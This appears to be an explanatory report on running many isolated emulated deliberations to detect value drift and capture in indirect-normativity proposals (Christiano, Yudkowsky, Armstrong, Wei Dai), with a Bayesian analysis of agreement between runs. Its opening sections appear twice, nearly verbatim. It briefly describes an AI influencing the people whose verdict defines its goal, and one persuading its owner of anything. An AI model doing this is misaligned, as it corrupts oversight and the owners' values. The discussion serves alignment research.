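# Running independent parallel deliberations to detect drift and capture

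## Emulated deliberation, drift and capture

Some plans for guiding a very capable AI system point it at the conclusion people would reach if they could think and talk for an extremely long time in a protected setting inside a computer, rather than at a written goal. This report calls that process *emulated deliberation*, in which people, or close computational models of them, reason together until they reach a conclusion that others will use. The participants might drift from the values they started with, or somebody might manipulate them, without anybody noticing. One suggested safeguard is to run many such deliberations from slightly different starting points, allow no contact between them, and compare their conclusions.

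### Defining a goal by what people would conclude

The idea behind these plans is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

Indirect normativity is attractive because direct instructions can go wrong in ways we don't foresee. Suppose a programmer tells a powerful system to make people happy, and the system drugs everyone. The programmer adds a clause against drugs, and the system finds another shortcut. There is no particular reason to expect the list of clauses to be complete before something awful happens. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that what people want is hard to specify, and recommended theories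 based on the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions. Most of us could not write out everything we care about, but given time we can often tell that a particular outcome would be bad, and indirect normativity relies on this ability.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea into a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He believed this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. In a separate essay, *Indirect decision theory*, he explains that he knows no simple specification of his own preferences, so he takes the value of a world to be how he would judge it after idealized reflection.

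The 2012 definition combines a mathematical description of a particular human brain with a description of an idealized computer of unlimited power, which the modelled person can use. The brain model is the one that an exhaustive search would pick out as the explanation of that person's brain scans. A formal specification of the programming language Python, running with unlimited memory, would be enough to describe the computer. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 discussion of the proposal, Christiano expected the person to start by making a very pleasant place to work and then to create some company, from copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The community takes as long as it needs, and the process then outputs a number that the real AI aims to make high. Since the people inside decide how to set the number,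 they can in effect reward whatever behaviour they have come to approve of.

The AI only needs to reason about what the process would probably output, so nobody has to build the unlimited computer. Similarly, a person can be fairly sure what a friend would say about a proposal without asking. The AI might work out early on, for example, that the community would give torture a low score. Some commenters doubted that a real system could draw these inferences from such an abstract definition.

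If it can, much still depends on what happens among the modelled people, and the commenters had many worries about that too. One imagined being shut in a box for life with a moral question, growing resentful or ill, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have the means to live well, but he conceded that their values might change in other ways. For example, someone who wakes up beside an apparently infinite computer will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical, and may then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter pointed out that the first person would have to organise a society of emulated people, keep it productive, and guard both the society and themselves against value drift, which seemed "far too hard for one person". Another worry was that the AI might find a way to influence the people whose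 verdict defines its goal.

### Runs, seeds and isolation

Suppose twelve emulated people have to settle how much animal suffering should count compared with human suffering. They talk for a thousand years of their own time and send out an answer. This is one *run*, a single deliberation from start to finish, without contact with any other.

A *seed* is whatever the organisers set differently at the start of each run. The same twelve people might begin by discussing farm animals in one run and insects in another. The organisers could also replace one of the twelve, start everyone tired instead of rested, or change the surroundings. The smallest seed would be a random number that determines who speaks first.

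*Isolation* means that no messages pass between runs. If the group in the fourth run thinks of an argument for ignoring insects, the group in the fifth will encounter it only if someone there thinks of it too. Isolated groups can still make the same mistake for the same reason if they start with the same library or with copies of the same person.

### How a deliberation goes wrong

*Drift* is a change in a group's values or beliefs that comes from accident and accumulation rather than from reasons the group would have accepted at the start. Suppose the twelve agree in their second year to set insects aside until they have finished the easier cases, which takes eighty years. By then the summaries everyone works from no longer mention why insects are missing, and new arguments build on those summaries. By year 300 the group holds it as a principle that insects do not count, although nobody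 lied or ever argued for that principle.

*Capture* is control of a deliberation's outcome by a person, faction, idea or outside system that steers it for its own ends. For example, one of the twelve keeps the archive and would like the answer to favour humans. She never falsifies a document, but she files the ones she dislikes where nobody will look. After a century or two, the others are reasoning honestly from the documents she has left within reach. A doctrine can also capture a group without anyone scheming, because those who hold it learn to distrust anyone who questions it.

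In this example, drift and capture each lead the group to sincerely believe that insects do not count. A reader who sees only this conclusion cannot tell whether drift, capture or good arguments produced it.

### Drift and honest changes of mind

A change in values cannot by itself be the warning sign of drift or capture, because there would be little point in a thousand years of thought that left everyone's opinions where they were. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor block the legitimate ones.

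Clear cases exist at both ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), an essay on theories that define value by what an idealized version of a person would care about. He imagines someone who wants to raise the average level of well-being, learns of the view's counterintuitive implications, and decides to raise the total instead. She could have followed that reasoning on the first day if somebody had explained it to her. The same is not true of the twelve people with the missing insects, because on their first day they would have recognised that the omission was due to scheduling.

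The cases in between are much harder. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns people into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that she too would become an egoist if she read it. She might see the book as brainwashing or as showing her a more compelling way to live, and after reading it she would certainly take the second view. Carlsmith finds no obvious answer to whether her idealized self should read it.

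Carlsmith tries out the criterion that if an orator could have persuaded you of anything, his success counts against the legitimacy of the change. But people would similarly have loved a different home town had they grown up there, and few of us regard that attachment as a corruption. The criterion also misses harmful ideas that persuade because of their content. Arithmetic has an independent standard, so someone who comes away believing that two plus two is five is wrong, however good the speech was. If values are whatever a person would arrive at under ideal conditions, which is the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no such standard.

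Asking the people who have changed does not help much either. Someone who has gained new values through a process will tend to approve of it, because it led to those values. A skilled brainwasher could get the victim to describe the experience as seeing the light. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." I expect a closed group to be worse at noticing its own drift than a single person. A person who drifts has friends who remember what she used to be like and may point out the change. When a whole group drifts together, its members check their opinions against people who have moved the same distance, so their sense of what is normal shifts too.

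## Emulated deliberation, drift and capture

Some plans for guiding a very capable AI system direct it toward the conclusion people would reach if they could think and talk for an extremely long time in a protected setting, rather than toward a written goal. In such an *emulated deliberation*, people, or close computational models of them, reason together inside a computer until they reach a conclusion that others will use. The participants might drift from the values they started with, or somebody might manipulate them, without anyone noticing. One suggested safeguard is to run many such deliberations from slightly different starting points, with no contact between them, and compare their conclusions.

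### Defining a goal by what people would conclude

The idea behind these plans is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

Indirect normativity is attractive because direct instructions can go wrong. Suppose a programmer tells a powerful system to make people happy, and the system drugs everyone. The programmer adds a clause against drugs, and the system finds another shortcut. There is no particular reason to expect the list of clauses to be complete before something awful happens. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that what people want is hard to specify, and recommended theories that look to the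 preferences a person would have under ideal conditions. Hardly anyone could write out everything they care about, but given time, people can often tell that a particular outcome would be bad, and indirect normativity uses this ability.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea into a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He believed this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In a separate essay, *Indirect decision theory*, he explains that he takes an indirect approach because he knows no simple specification of his own preferences. He therefore defines the value of a world as how he would judge it after idealized reflection.

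The 2012 definition combines a mathematical description of a particular human brain with a description of an idealized computer of unlimited power, so that the modelled person can use the computer. The brain description is the model that an exhaustive search would pick out as the explanation of that person's brain scans. For the computer, a formal specification of the programming language Python, running with unlimited memory, would do. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 discussion of the proposal, Christiano expected the person to start by making a very pleasant place to work and then to create companions, who might be copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The community takes as long as it needs, and the process then outputs a number, which the real AI has the goal of making high. Since the people inside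 decide how to set the number, they can in effect reward whatever behaviour they have come to approve of.

The AI only has to reason about what the process would probably output, so nobody has to build the unlimited computer. In the same way, a person can be fairly sure what a friend would say about a proposal without asking. For instance, the AI might work out early on that the community would give torture a low score. Some commenters doubted that a real system could draw such inferences from such an abstract definition.

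Even if it can, much depends on what happens among the modelled people, and commenters had worries about that too. One imagined a person shut in a box for life with a moral question, who grows resentful or ill and gives the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have the means to live well, but he conceded that their values might change in other ways. For example, someone who wakes up beside an apparently infinite computer will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical, and may then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter pointed out that the first person would have to organise a society of emulated people, keep it productive, and guard both the society and themselves against value drift, which seemed "far too hard for one person". Another worry was that the AI might find a way to influence the people whose verdict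 defines its goal.

### Runs, seeds and isolation

Suppose twelve emulated people have to decide how much animal suffering should count relative to human suffering. They talk for a thousand subjective years and then send out an answer. This is one *run*, a single deliberation from start to finish, without contact with any other.

A *seed* is whatever the organisers set differently at the start of each run. The same twelve people might discuss farm animals first in one run and insects first in another. The organisers could also replace one of the twelve, start everyone tired instead of rested, or change the surroundings. The smallest seed would be a random number that determines who speaks first.

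*Isolation* means that no messages pass between runs. If the group in the fourth run finds an argument for ignoring insects, the group in the fifth will encounter it only if someone there thinks of it too. Isolated groups can still make the same mistake for the same reason if they start with the same library or with copies of the same person.

### How a deliberation goes wrong

*Drift* is a change in a group's values or beliefs that comes from accident and accumulation rather than from reasons the group would have accepted at the start. Suppose the twelve agree in their second year to leave insects aside until they have finished the easier cases, which takes eighty years. By then the summaries that everyone works from no longer mention why insects are missing, and new arguments build on those summaries. By year 300 the group holds it as a principle that insects do not count, although nobody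 lied or ever argued for that principle.

*Capture* occurs when a person, faction or outside system steers a deliberation's outcome for its own ends, or when an idea comes to control that outcome. Suppose one of the twelve keeps the archive and would like the answer to favour humans. She never falsifies a document, but she files the ones she dislikes where nobody will look. After a century or two, the others are reasoning honestly from documents she has selected. A doctrine can also take over a group without anyone scheming, because those who hold it learn to distrust anyone who questions it.

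In this example, drift and capture both leave the group sincerely believing that insects do not count. A reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether drift, capture or good arguments produced it.

### Drift and honest changes of mind

A change in values cannot by itself be a warning sign of drift or capture, because a thousand years of thought would have little point if it left everyone's opinions unchanged. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones.

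Some cases are clear. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes someone who wants to raise the average level of well-being, learns more about the view's counterintuitive implications, and switches to raising the total. She could have followed that reasoning on the first day if someone had explained it to her. The twelve people with the missing insects are in a different position, because on their first day they would have recognised that the insects were left out for scheduling reasons.

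Other cases are much harder. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns people into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that she too would become an egoist if she read it. She might regard the book as brainwashing, or as revealing a more compelling way to live, and after reading it she would take the second view. Carlsmith finds no obvious answer to whether her idealized self should read it.

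Carlsmith considers the criterion that if an orator could have persuaded his listeners of anything, his success counts against the legitimacy of the change in their views. But people would also have loved a different home town had they grown up there, and that attachment hardly seems a corruption. The criterion also misses harmful ideas that persuade because of their content. Arithmetic has an independent standard, so someone who comes away believing that two plus two is five is wrong, however good the speech was. There is no such standard for values if they are whatever a person would arrive at under ideal conditions, which is the view Carlsmith is examining.

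Asking the people who have changed does not help much either. Someone who comes out of a process with new values can easily approve of the process because it led to those values. A skilled brainwasher could get the victim to describe the experience as seeing the light. "Self-ratification is too cheap," as Carlsmith puts it. A closed group is probably less able to notice drift than a single person. A person who drifts has friends who remember what she used to be like and may remark on the change. When a whole group drifts together, each member checks their opinions against people who have drifted just as far.

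Emulation seems to offer one solution, because the organisers could save a copy of the twelve as they were on the first day and ask that copy to judge the final reasons. This would probably catch the drift in the insect case. It would work less well for a conclusion that depends on centuries of new concepts, because the first-day copy would have to learn the concepts before it could judge, and that learning would itself be a long deliberation that could drift. Carlsmith imagines a vastly enlarged version of himself that recommends a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, says it is "kind of like happiness", and cannot explain further. Checking each step separately runs into a related problem. Carlsmith considers a rule under which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years' thought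 about that step alone. He asks why there should be ten copies rather than a hundred, and who would check the second ten.

### What a single run leaves out

So neither the people inside a run nor the people who receive its answer are in a good position to judge whether it went well. They also cannot see how easily the answer could have been different.

Carlsmith suspects that small accidents could very easily change the values a person ends up with. Someone who reads the same books in a different order might reach quite different values, and the procedure they would set up for resolving their own moral conflicts might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. Similarly, a commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that the modelled person has to design an environment from scratch, so early choices could affect later ones and the whole system might behave chaotically. Nobody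 knows whether long reflection would reduce the effects of such accidents or amplify them.

A single run cannot show how often the deliberation would reach the same answer from other starting points. Suppose the twelve would decide against insects from 98 of every 100 starting points, or from only 35, with the other 65 leading to several other answers. One run could produce the same message, word for word, in either case, but we should rely on it much more in the first. Likewise, the usual statistical estimate of the spread among *n* measurements divides by *n* − 1, which is zero for a single measurement, so the spread cannot be estimated.

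The group's confidence is no substitute, since people can be sure of a view that they hold because of who spoke first. Reading the full record of the run would be more useful and might expose the archivist, but the record covers only the path the group took. To learn about other paths, somebody has to restart the deliberation with a different seed. Comparing the runs might then provide the information missing from the record.

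How useful the comparison is depends on three questions. The first is whether *divergence*, when runs that start alike reach different conclusions, signals drift or just a question with several acceptable answers. The second is whether *convergence*, when runs that start differently reach the same conclusion, signals correctness or a mistake they all made. The third is how well the check works under a *shared influence*, a cause that pushes every run toward the same conclusion. If an archivist corrupts one run in twenty, that run should stand out, but if she corrupts all twenty, the runs may agree perfectly.

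### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has emulated a human being, so nobody has tried any of this on emulated people. The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is that of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts it at a little over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many, and the paper describes modelling it as out of reach. Emulation also requires more than a static wiring map, because an emulation has to run. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* reports that simulations approaching the scale of a human brain exist, but they use simplified biophysics and do not reproduce any particular person.

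Planned brain emulations are more ambitious than those achieved so far. The Decoder reported that the start-up Eon Systems, which began with a fruit fly, aims to emulate a mouse brain within two years and, in the long term, a human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to model the human brain from data that scientists plan to collect over five years, and notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility.

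The evidence therefore has to come from substitutes. Mathematics can show what agreement between runs would imply under stated assumptions, but not whether emulated people would satisfy them. Isolated human communities have had centuries to change, but they weren't deliberating on a common question. Groups in experiments do deliberate on a set question, but usually only for hours or days. With AI models, a researcher can repeat a discussion as often as the budget allows and vary one thing at a time. This matches the procedure most closely, but it replaces the people with models.

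## Proposals to run many deliberations and compare them

The proposals to compare deliberations are mostly short. One is part of a 2004 plan for giving an AI its goal, another is a few lines under a 2019 essay, and the most recent comes from an online discussion that was still going in 2026. The proposals address different worries, so they differ in what they would vary and compare.

### Working out what humankind would want

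In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should start by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond, a helpful friend who knows the diamond is in box B would give him that box instead. The AI would do something similar for much larger questions, modeling both individual minds and how people influence each other, rather than predicting what each person would decide alone.

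What Fred would want is much less clear for larger questions. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and has to say how someone should program an AI. Fred would need years of education first, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky introduces three terms for what can go wrong and calls them provisional.

*Spread* is how unpredictable or random a person's extrapolated wish is. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can predict. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, you would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium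 distance, you would need a long education before the answer looked obvious, and at a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

Comparing runs is a way to measure spread, which is small if the twelve emulated people reach the same verdict on insects from nearly every starting point. In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI instead estimates the spread by predicting how things would go under different circumstances, without having separate groups deliberate. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition after a perfect extrapolation.

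Runs can agree with one another (small spread) and still reach a conclusion that people today would struggle to understand (long distance). A hundred runs could all recommend filling the world with Carlsmith's tiny mirror-like machines, and the people outside would still have no idea why. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. The AI should need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from one.

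Within two days, Yudkowsky worried that these rules demanded so much agreement that a bad starting procedure would be too hard to replace, and he decided that they might belong in a later arrangement instead. The same worry applies to any comparison of runs that treats disagreement as a reason to keep the existing arrangement, since that arrangement may be the mistake.

He also specified that when spread and muddle are too high, the AI "does not guess" but leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If it cannot predict what people will decide, it should leave them the option of deciding. He accepted that humankind might not want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

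### Trying different starting procedures

Somebody first has to define what counts as knowing more or being a better person. Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable definitions might all lead to roughly the same place, or to different *resting points*, sets of views that a deliberation tends to return to once it is near them. He suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting procedures, see where each one ends up, and check whether one clearly stands out as best. It would judge this by predicting what humane philosophers would think of the whole range.

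If several end points were stable and satisfactory, Yudkowsky would accept any of them, provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. He did not expect to remove the influence of accidents. He noted that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might affect the fate of humanity, and that the program's random seeds might too. He joked that he would choose the seeds by rolling thirteen dice.

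Surveying several different procedures can reveal an error that more runs of one procedure would miss. Suppose the method for making people "better" also makes them more obedient. A thousand runs of this method might agree on the virtues of obedience, while a different method could expose the problem. But predicting what the humane philosophers would say also requires a method, and if that method is biased towards obedience, the survey's results will be too.

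Another danger is trying procedures until one gives a pleasing answer. Yudkowsky would let the AI test only a few definitions of what humanity wants, and it should look for a coherent answer rather than a particular one. It might vary how far into the future to extrapolate and try two orders of evaluation. If none of these gave a coherent result, it should give up.

Yudkowsky also suggested a limit of about three attempts for the programmers, who might reject an outcome and start again with a different plan. Choosing one of three outcomes gives the chooser about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. Sixteen attempts would give four bits, and Yudkowsky thought anyone who needed that many should rethink the whole strategy. Parallel runs are meant to guard against capture, but an organiser who could read all their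 conclusions and use whichever she liked best could capture the outcome herself. By the same calculation, she would have about 6.6 bits of influence with a hundred runs and about 20 with a million.

Restricting what the reader can send back is one way to limit this influence. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was unsure whether the plan needed one. An American from 1800 would find much to hate about the year 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge's horror might therefore mean that the deliberation had gone wrong or that the judge's own values still needed to improve a great deal.

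### Ten thousand years in a sealed house

In *Would I think for ten thousand years?*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) objected to plans that leave key decisions to idealized versions of ourselves. People had told him that designing a safe AI takes a lot of thinking anyway, so nothing could be wrong with having a copy of himself do the thinking. Armstrong answered that thinking can change the thinker's values as well as solve a specific problem. He considered it much safer to ask ten copies of himself to work on theorems for a subjective week each than to do whatever one copy recommends after ten thousand years of thinking about morality.

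Part of the difference is that a mathematician who has not changed at all can check a proof. For cases between the two extremes, Armstrong suggested using common sense about how long the copies think, what kind of problem they are given, and how much information they send out. A copy whose values have drifted can do less damage with a yes-or-no answer than with a 500-page book.

In the comments, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked why anyone had to solve this problem now, when the idealized person could spend the first few years working out how to prevent drift. Dai was more worried about the start, since a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad, and a group would need somebody to design a healthy social life for it. Armstrong replied that he had already found problems in such plans that other people had not expected. He thought the plan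 would have failed if one of those people had been the one deliberating.

Armstrong then compared these plans with locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years to see what they produced. He expected everyone to notice the flaws in that idea, but found people more willing to accept a similar plan once it involved a simulation. Researchers normally work in many institutions and get feedback from each other and from society. A simulation would cut them off from most of this and would probably feel much stranger than a house. Armstrong also wasn't sure how he would react if he knew others could adjust his emotions or how tired he was. Organisers would be using this kind of control if they started one run with tired participants and another with rested ones.

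Comparing a hundred sealed houses would show whether isolation affects groups in different ways, but it would not restore the missing feedback. If ten years without outside contact makes nearly every group a little more dogmatic, all hundred could become dogmatic about the same things. Dai replied to Armstrong that the real world will soon be alien too, and will change people's values in its own way. A carefully designed virtual environment might then be the safer place to think.

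### Learning how well the answers agree before reading them

Another commenter under Armstrong's essay asked what the alternative was. Someone who doesn't rely on ten thousand years of thought has to act after less thought, which is not obviously better. The commenter suggested running several copies of oneself with slightly randomized starting conditions, for periods ranging perhaps from one week to ten thousand years. The original person would learn how strongly the copies' answers converged before seeing any of them, and strong convergence would probably make the person less worried about the answer.

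This is nearly the whole proposal, but it contains two useful ideas. The first is to vary the length of the runs. If the copies that thought for a century agree with those that thought for ten thousand years, the extra time has probably not made them drift. If the century-long copies agree with each other but the older ones disagree widely among themselves, drift is more likely, although the older copies may also have found real difficulties. The organisers would need several copies at each length, because with only one they could not separate the effect of time from the effect of the starting conditions.

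The second idea, to reveal convergence before content, lets people decide in advance how much agreement they require. For example, they might decide to take an answer seriously if at least 90 of 100 copies give it. Someone who reads the answers first will be tempted to accept 60 copies for a conclusion she likes and to demand 99 for one she dislikes. Seeing the level of agreement first also gives some protection against persuasive arguments. If one corrupted copy makes a brilliant case for egoism, the reader will at least know before reading it that the other 99 disagreed.

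Someone or something still has to compare the sealed answers. This is easy if each copy only says yes or no to whether insects count. It is harder if one copy says insects count in proportion to their number of neurons and another says only swarms count. The two might agree about most practical decisions, but for completely different reasons. Whoever or whatever decides whether to treat them as the same answer can make the convergence look strong or weak, and the original person will see only the result.

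The same commenter suggested restricting what the copies may think about. A copy who lives a full life for ten thousand years has more opportunities to drift than one who works on a single problem. But the commenter made an exception for the question of what morality is, where some change in values might be exactly what one wants. Unfortunately, emulated deliberations are meant largely to answer such questions.

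Another participant worried less that values would drift than that they would become fixed on the wrong things. Some people form their values when they are young and defend them for life, whatever happens around them. A copy of such a person would give the same answer after a century as after ten thousand years, so stability over time can come from rigidity as well as from good reasoning. Randomized starts would help if different copies became fixed on different values, but slight changes might leave all of them with the original person's convictions.

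### Counting the conclusions of simulated civilizations

Wei Dai later proposed a much larger comparison. He imagined a person or civilization that is not very good at philosophy, as he considered himself to be, but has a huge amount of computing power, perhaps obtained by an AI that tries to do what they want. They can't trust the AI's philosophical judgment, and it might be able to talk them into anything. Dai suggested using some of the computing power to simulate a diverse range of civilizations and looking at the distribution of arguments and conclusions those civilizations reach.

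He wanted variety because a single civilization may fall into a cognitive trap that its members cannot see. For example, if humans overvalue fairness because they evolved in small groups, a civilization with a different history might not share the bias.

One reader found the scenario improbable because the civilization would have to be bad at philosophy yet wise enough to know it, technically advanced enough to run the simulations, and coordinated enough to stop anyone from misusing the same technology. Dai replied that even very competent civilizations might want the check, because it is hard to be certain of one's own philosophical competence. Thousands or even millions of simulations would use very little compared with the resources of a universe, which a philosophical mistake could waste. A civilization might also be running such simulations for other reasons, in which case getting philosophical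 ideas from them would take almost no extra resources.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different objection. He described an AI that could persuade its owner of several incompatible answers while saying only things it believed. When asked about ethics, the AI says that only reducing suffering matters, but further questions show that by "suffering" it basically means training loss, the error score that developers reduce when they train a model. The traditional solution is to ask the AI what its owner would conclude with more intelligence and time, and to have it explain any ways the conclusion depends on where the owner starts. Kokotajlo took Dai to be proposing that the AI search the simulated civilizations for reasoning that might appeal to the owner. But an owner who trusts the AI to select good reasoning could instead ask it to do ten thousand years of philosophy in a style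 the owner accepts.

Dai answered that he might be too biased or corrupted to be a good starting point, and that he did not want the AI to pick out attractive arguments. He would put all the conclusions, unfiltered, in a secure database that nobody reads at first. Relatively simple programs would collect statistics, such as what percentage of civilizations believe they have solved ethics, how many clusters of solutions there are, and whether particular kinds of civilization tend to reach particular conclusions. He worried that some of the arguments might be dangerous to read, and that using an advanced AI to read them might be dangerous too. The statistics could suggest which clusters are safer or more promising to read. He had not yet decided what precautions to take after that.

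This answers part of Kokotajlo's objection. An AI that chooses ten arguments out of a million greatly influences what its owner believes, and a program that counts has much less influence. The statistics would also contain information that the AI's own philosophy would not. Suppose 70% of civilizations descended from solitary animals decide that only one's own welfare matters, and only 5% of those descended from social animals do. The owner, who descends from social apes, would learn something about where her own opinions come from.

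But the AI presumably still builds the civilizations. If 900 out of 1,000 have human-like minds, then 90% agreement may show only what the AI chose to simulate. The simple programs are another weak point. A program that groups texts by their vocabulary could easily put "only suffering matters" in the same cluster as a long attack on that view. A program that understands the arguments well enough to separate them might also be able to mislead its owner, or be persuaded by what it reads. The organisers could instead have each civilization fill in a fixed questionnaire. Simple programs could count the answers reliably, but they would miss any conclusion the questionnaire didn't allow for.

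### How the proposals differ

| | Yudkowsky | Commenter under Armstrong's essay | Wei Dai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What varies** | Chance events and the starting procedure | One person's starting conditions and the time to think | The kind of civilization |
| **What the comparison covers** | Predictions of what people would want | The copies' answers | Conclusions and arguments on many philosophical problems |
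| **Who reads the result** | The AI, and possibly a Last Judge | The original person, who first learns how well the answers agree | Simple programs, and perhaps people later |
| **What agreement leads to** | The AI may act | The person worries less | A cluster that may be worth examining |
| **What disagreement leads to** | The AI does not guess | Presumably, the person worries more | Several clusters, and clues about what separates them |

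Agreement means different things in the three columns because the seeds differ in size. If a hundred copies of one person agree, the answer probably does not depend on trivial details of her day, but it may still depend on her upbringing, language, or species. Agreement among very different civilizations would rule out many more accidental influences, but it is also less likely. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, since a species that eats its young, for example, might reach different conclusions about childhood without any drift.

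Only Yudkowsky specifies what to do when the deliberations disagree, and his rule works best when waiting is safe. If a rival project will finish its own AI next month, a rule that "does not guess" may leave somebody else to make the decision. Dai's proposal can make more use of disagreement because it treats the pattern as information about why the conclusions differ. But he doesn't provide a rule for turning the pattern into a decision, which someone who has to act would still need.

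### More people in each run or more runs

All of these proposals depend on somebody noticing when a deliberation is going wrong. In a separate discussion of indirect normativity, Armstrong pointed out that we can already name some ways idealized people might go astray, such as harmful social pressure. He concluded that whatever such people decide cannot serve as a definition of human values. Someone replied that the people inside the deliberation can discuss these dangers too. They could develop a theory of what goes wrong, quarantine parts of the process, and study those parts from outside. They would then be able to fix any failure that somebody can foresee.

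Armstrong called this an almost fully general way of leaving problems to our wiser selves. He had thought of some of the dangers himself and did not trust other people to think of them before altering themselves. But he didn't think he was special, so other people would presumably spot problems he would miss. This suggested including a huge number of different people, but a larger group would also be more likely to fail through bad group dynamics unless somebody designed it carefully beforehand.

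Separate runs reduce this problem, but they also keep useful warnings from spreading. Suppose only one of 300 participants would notice a certain flaw in the plan. In a single run, she can warn everybody, although a dominant faction might silence her. In 25 isolated runs of twelve, a bad faction can spoil only its own run, but her warning also reaches only her own run. The organisers might then see one correct run disagree with the other 24. They would have to read its reasons to learn that it was correct, which is hard to reconcile with Dai's wish to leave the arguments unread.

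Quarantine would let the insiders make a similar comparison. The twelve could start a smaller group, leave it alone for fifty years, and see whether its members become strange. This would work well early on. By year 600 the twelve may have drifted, in which case a quarantined group that had kept its original values would look strange to them.

Participants also discussed whether people today are in a better position than their successors to solve these problems. Armstrong thought they are in one respect, because we understand the pressures on us now better than the pressures on simulated people in the future, and we agree with our present values more than with whatever values those people may acquire. He wanted to solve the problems about values early and leave the technical problems to the simulated people. Another participant thought a complete theory of human values was unnecessary if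 the simulated people started with a critical set of considerations from which they could work out the rest.

### The cost to the people inside

Dai estimates that the simulations would use few resources compared with those of a universe. If emulated people are conscious, what they experience also matters morally. Twelve people deliberating for a thousand years would live through 12,000 years of experience in total, and a hundred such runs would contain 1.2 million. People may also suffer most in the runs that go badly, which the comparison is supposed to detect.

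Yudkowsky considered what to do if an AI could predict people only by simulating them in such detail that the simulations became people. He hoped to rely on approximate predictions instead. Predictions about a whole population can be fairly reliable even if predictions about individuals are not, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. But he worried that a ban on conscious simulations might introduce systematic biases, or prevent the AI from predicting some decisions at all, such as the decision about which simulations count as conscious. Extra runs would not remove these biases, because every run would use the same simplified people.

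## Probability theory: what agreement between runs can show

The commenter under Armstrong's essay expected strong convergence to make the original person less worried about the answer. How reassuring convergence should be depends largely on how often the runs would agree on that answer if it were wrong.

### Agreement between independent runs

Suppose several runs consider how much an insect's suffering matters. One possible answer, A, is that it matters a thousandth as much as a person's. Let *p* be the probability that a run gives A if A is right, and *q* the probability that it gives A if A is wrong. For illustration, take *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1.

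The organisers initially give A a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, a run that gives answer A multiplies these odds by *p*/*q*, which is 6. The odds are now 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A second agreeing run raises the probability to 80%, and a third raises it to 96%. In general, *n* agreeing runs multiply the starting odds by (*p*/*q*)ⁿ, so three runs multiply them by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216.

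This multiplication requires *independence*: once you know the true answer, knowing one run's error doesn't help you predict another's. Independent runs will still tend to agree, because each is more likely to give answer A if A is right. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, argue that two independent testimonies in a criminal trial are not necessarily more trustworthy than one, but they are if the crime screens them off from each other, meaning that once we know whether the defendant did it, one witness's testimony no longer helps us predict the other's.

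The result depends on *q* as much as on *p*. If the runs could only answer yes or no, and were right 60% of the time, *q* would be 0.4. Three agreeing runs would then multiply the odds by about 3.4 instead of 216, and the 10% would rise only to 27%. These runs are right just as often, but they agree on a wrong answer more often because there is only one they can give.

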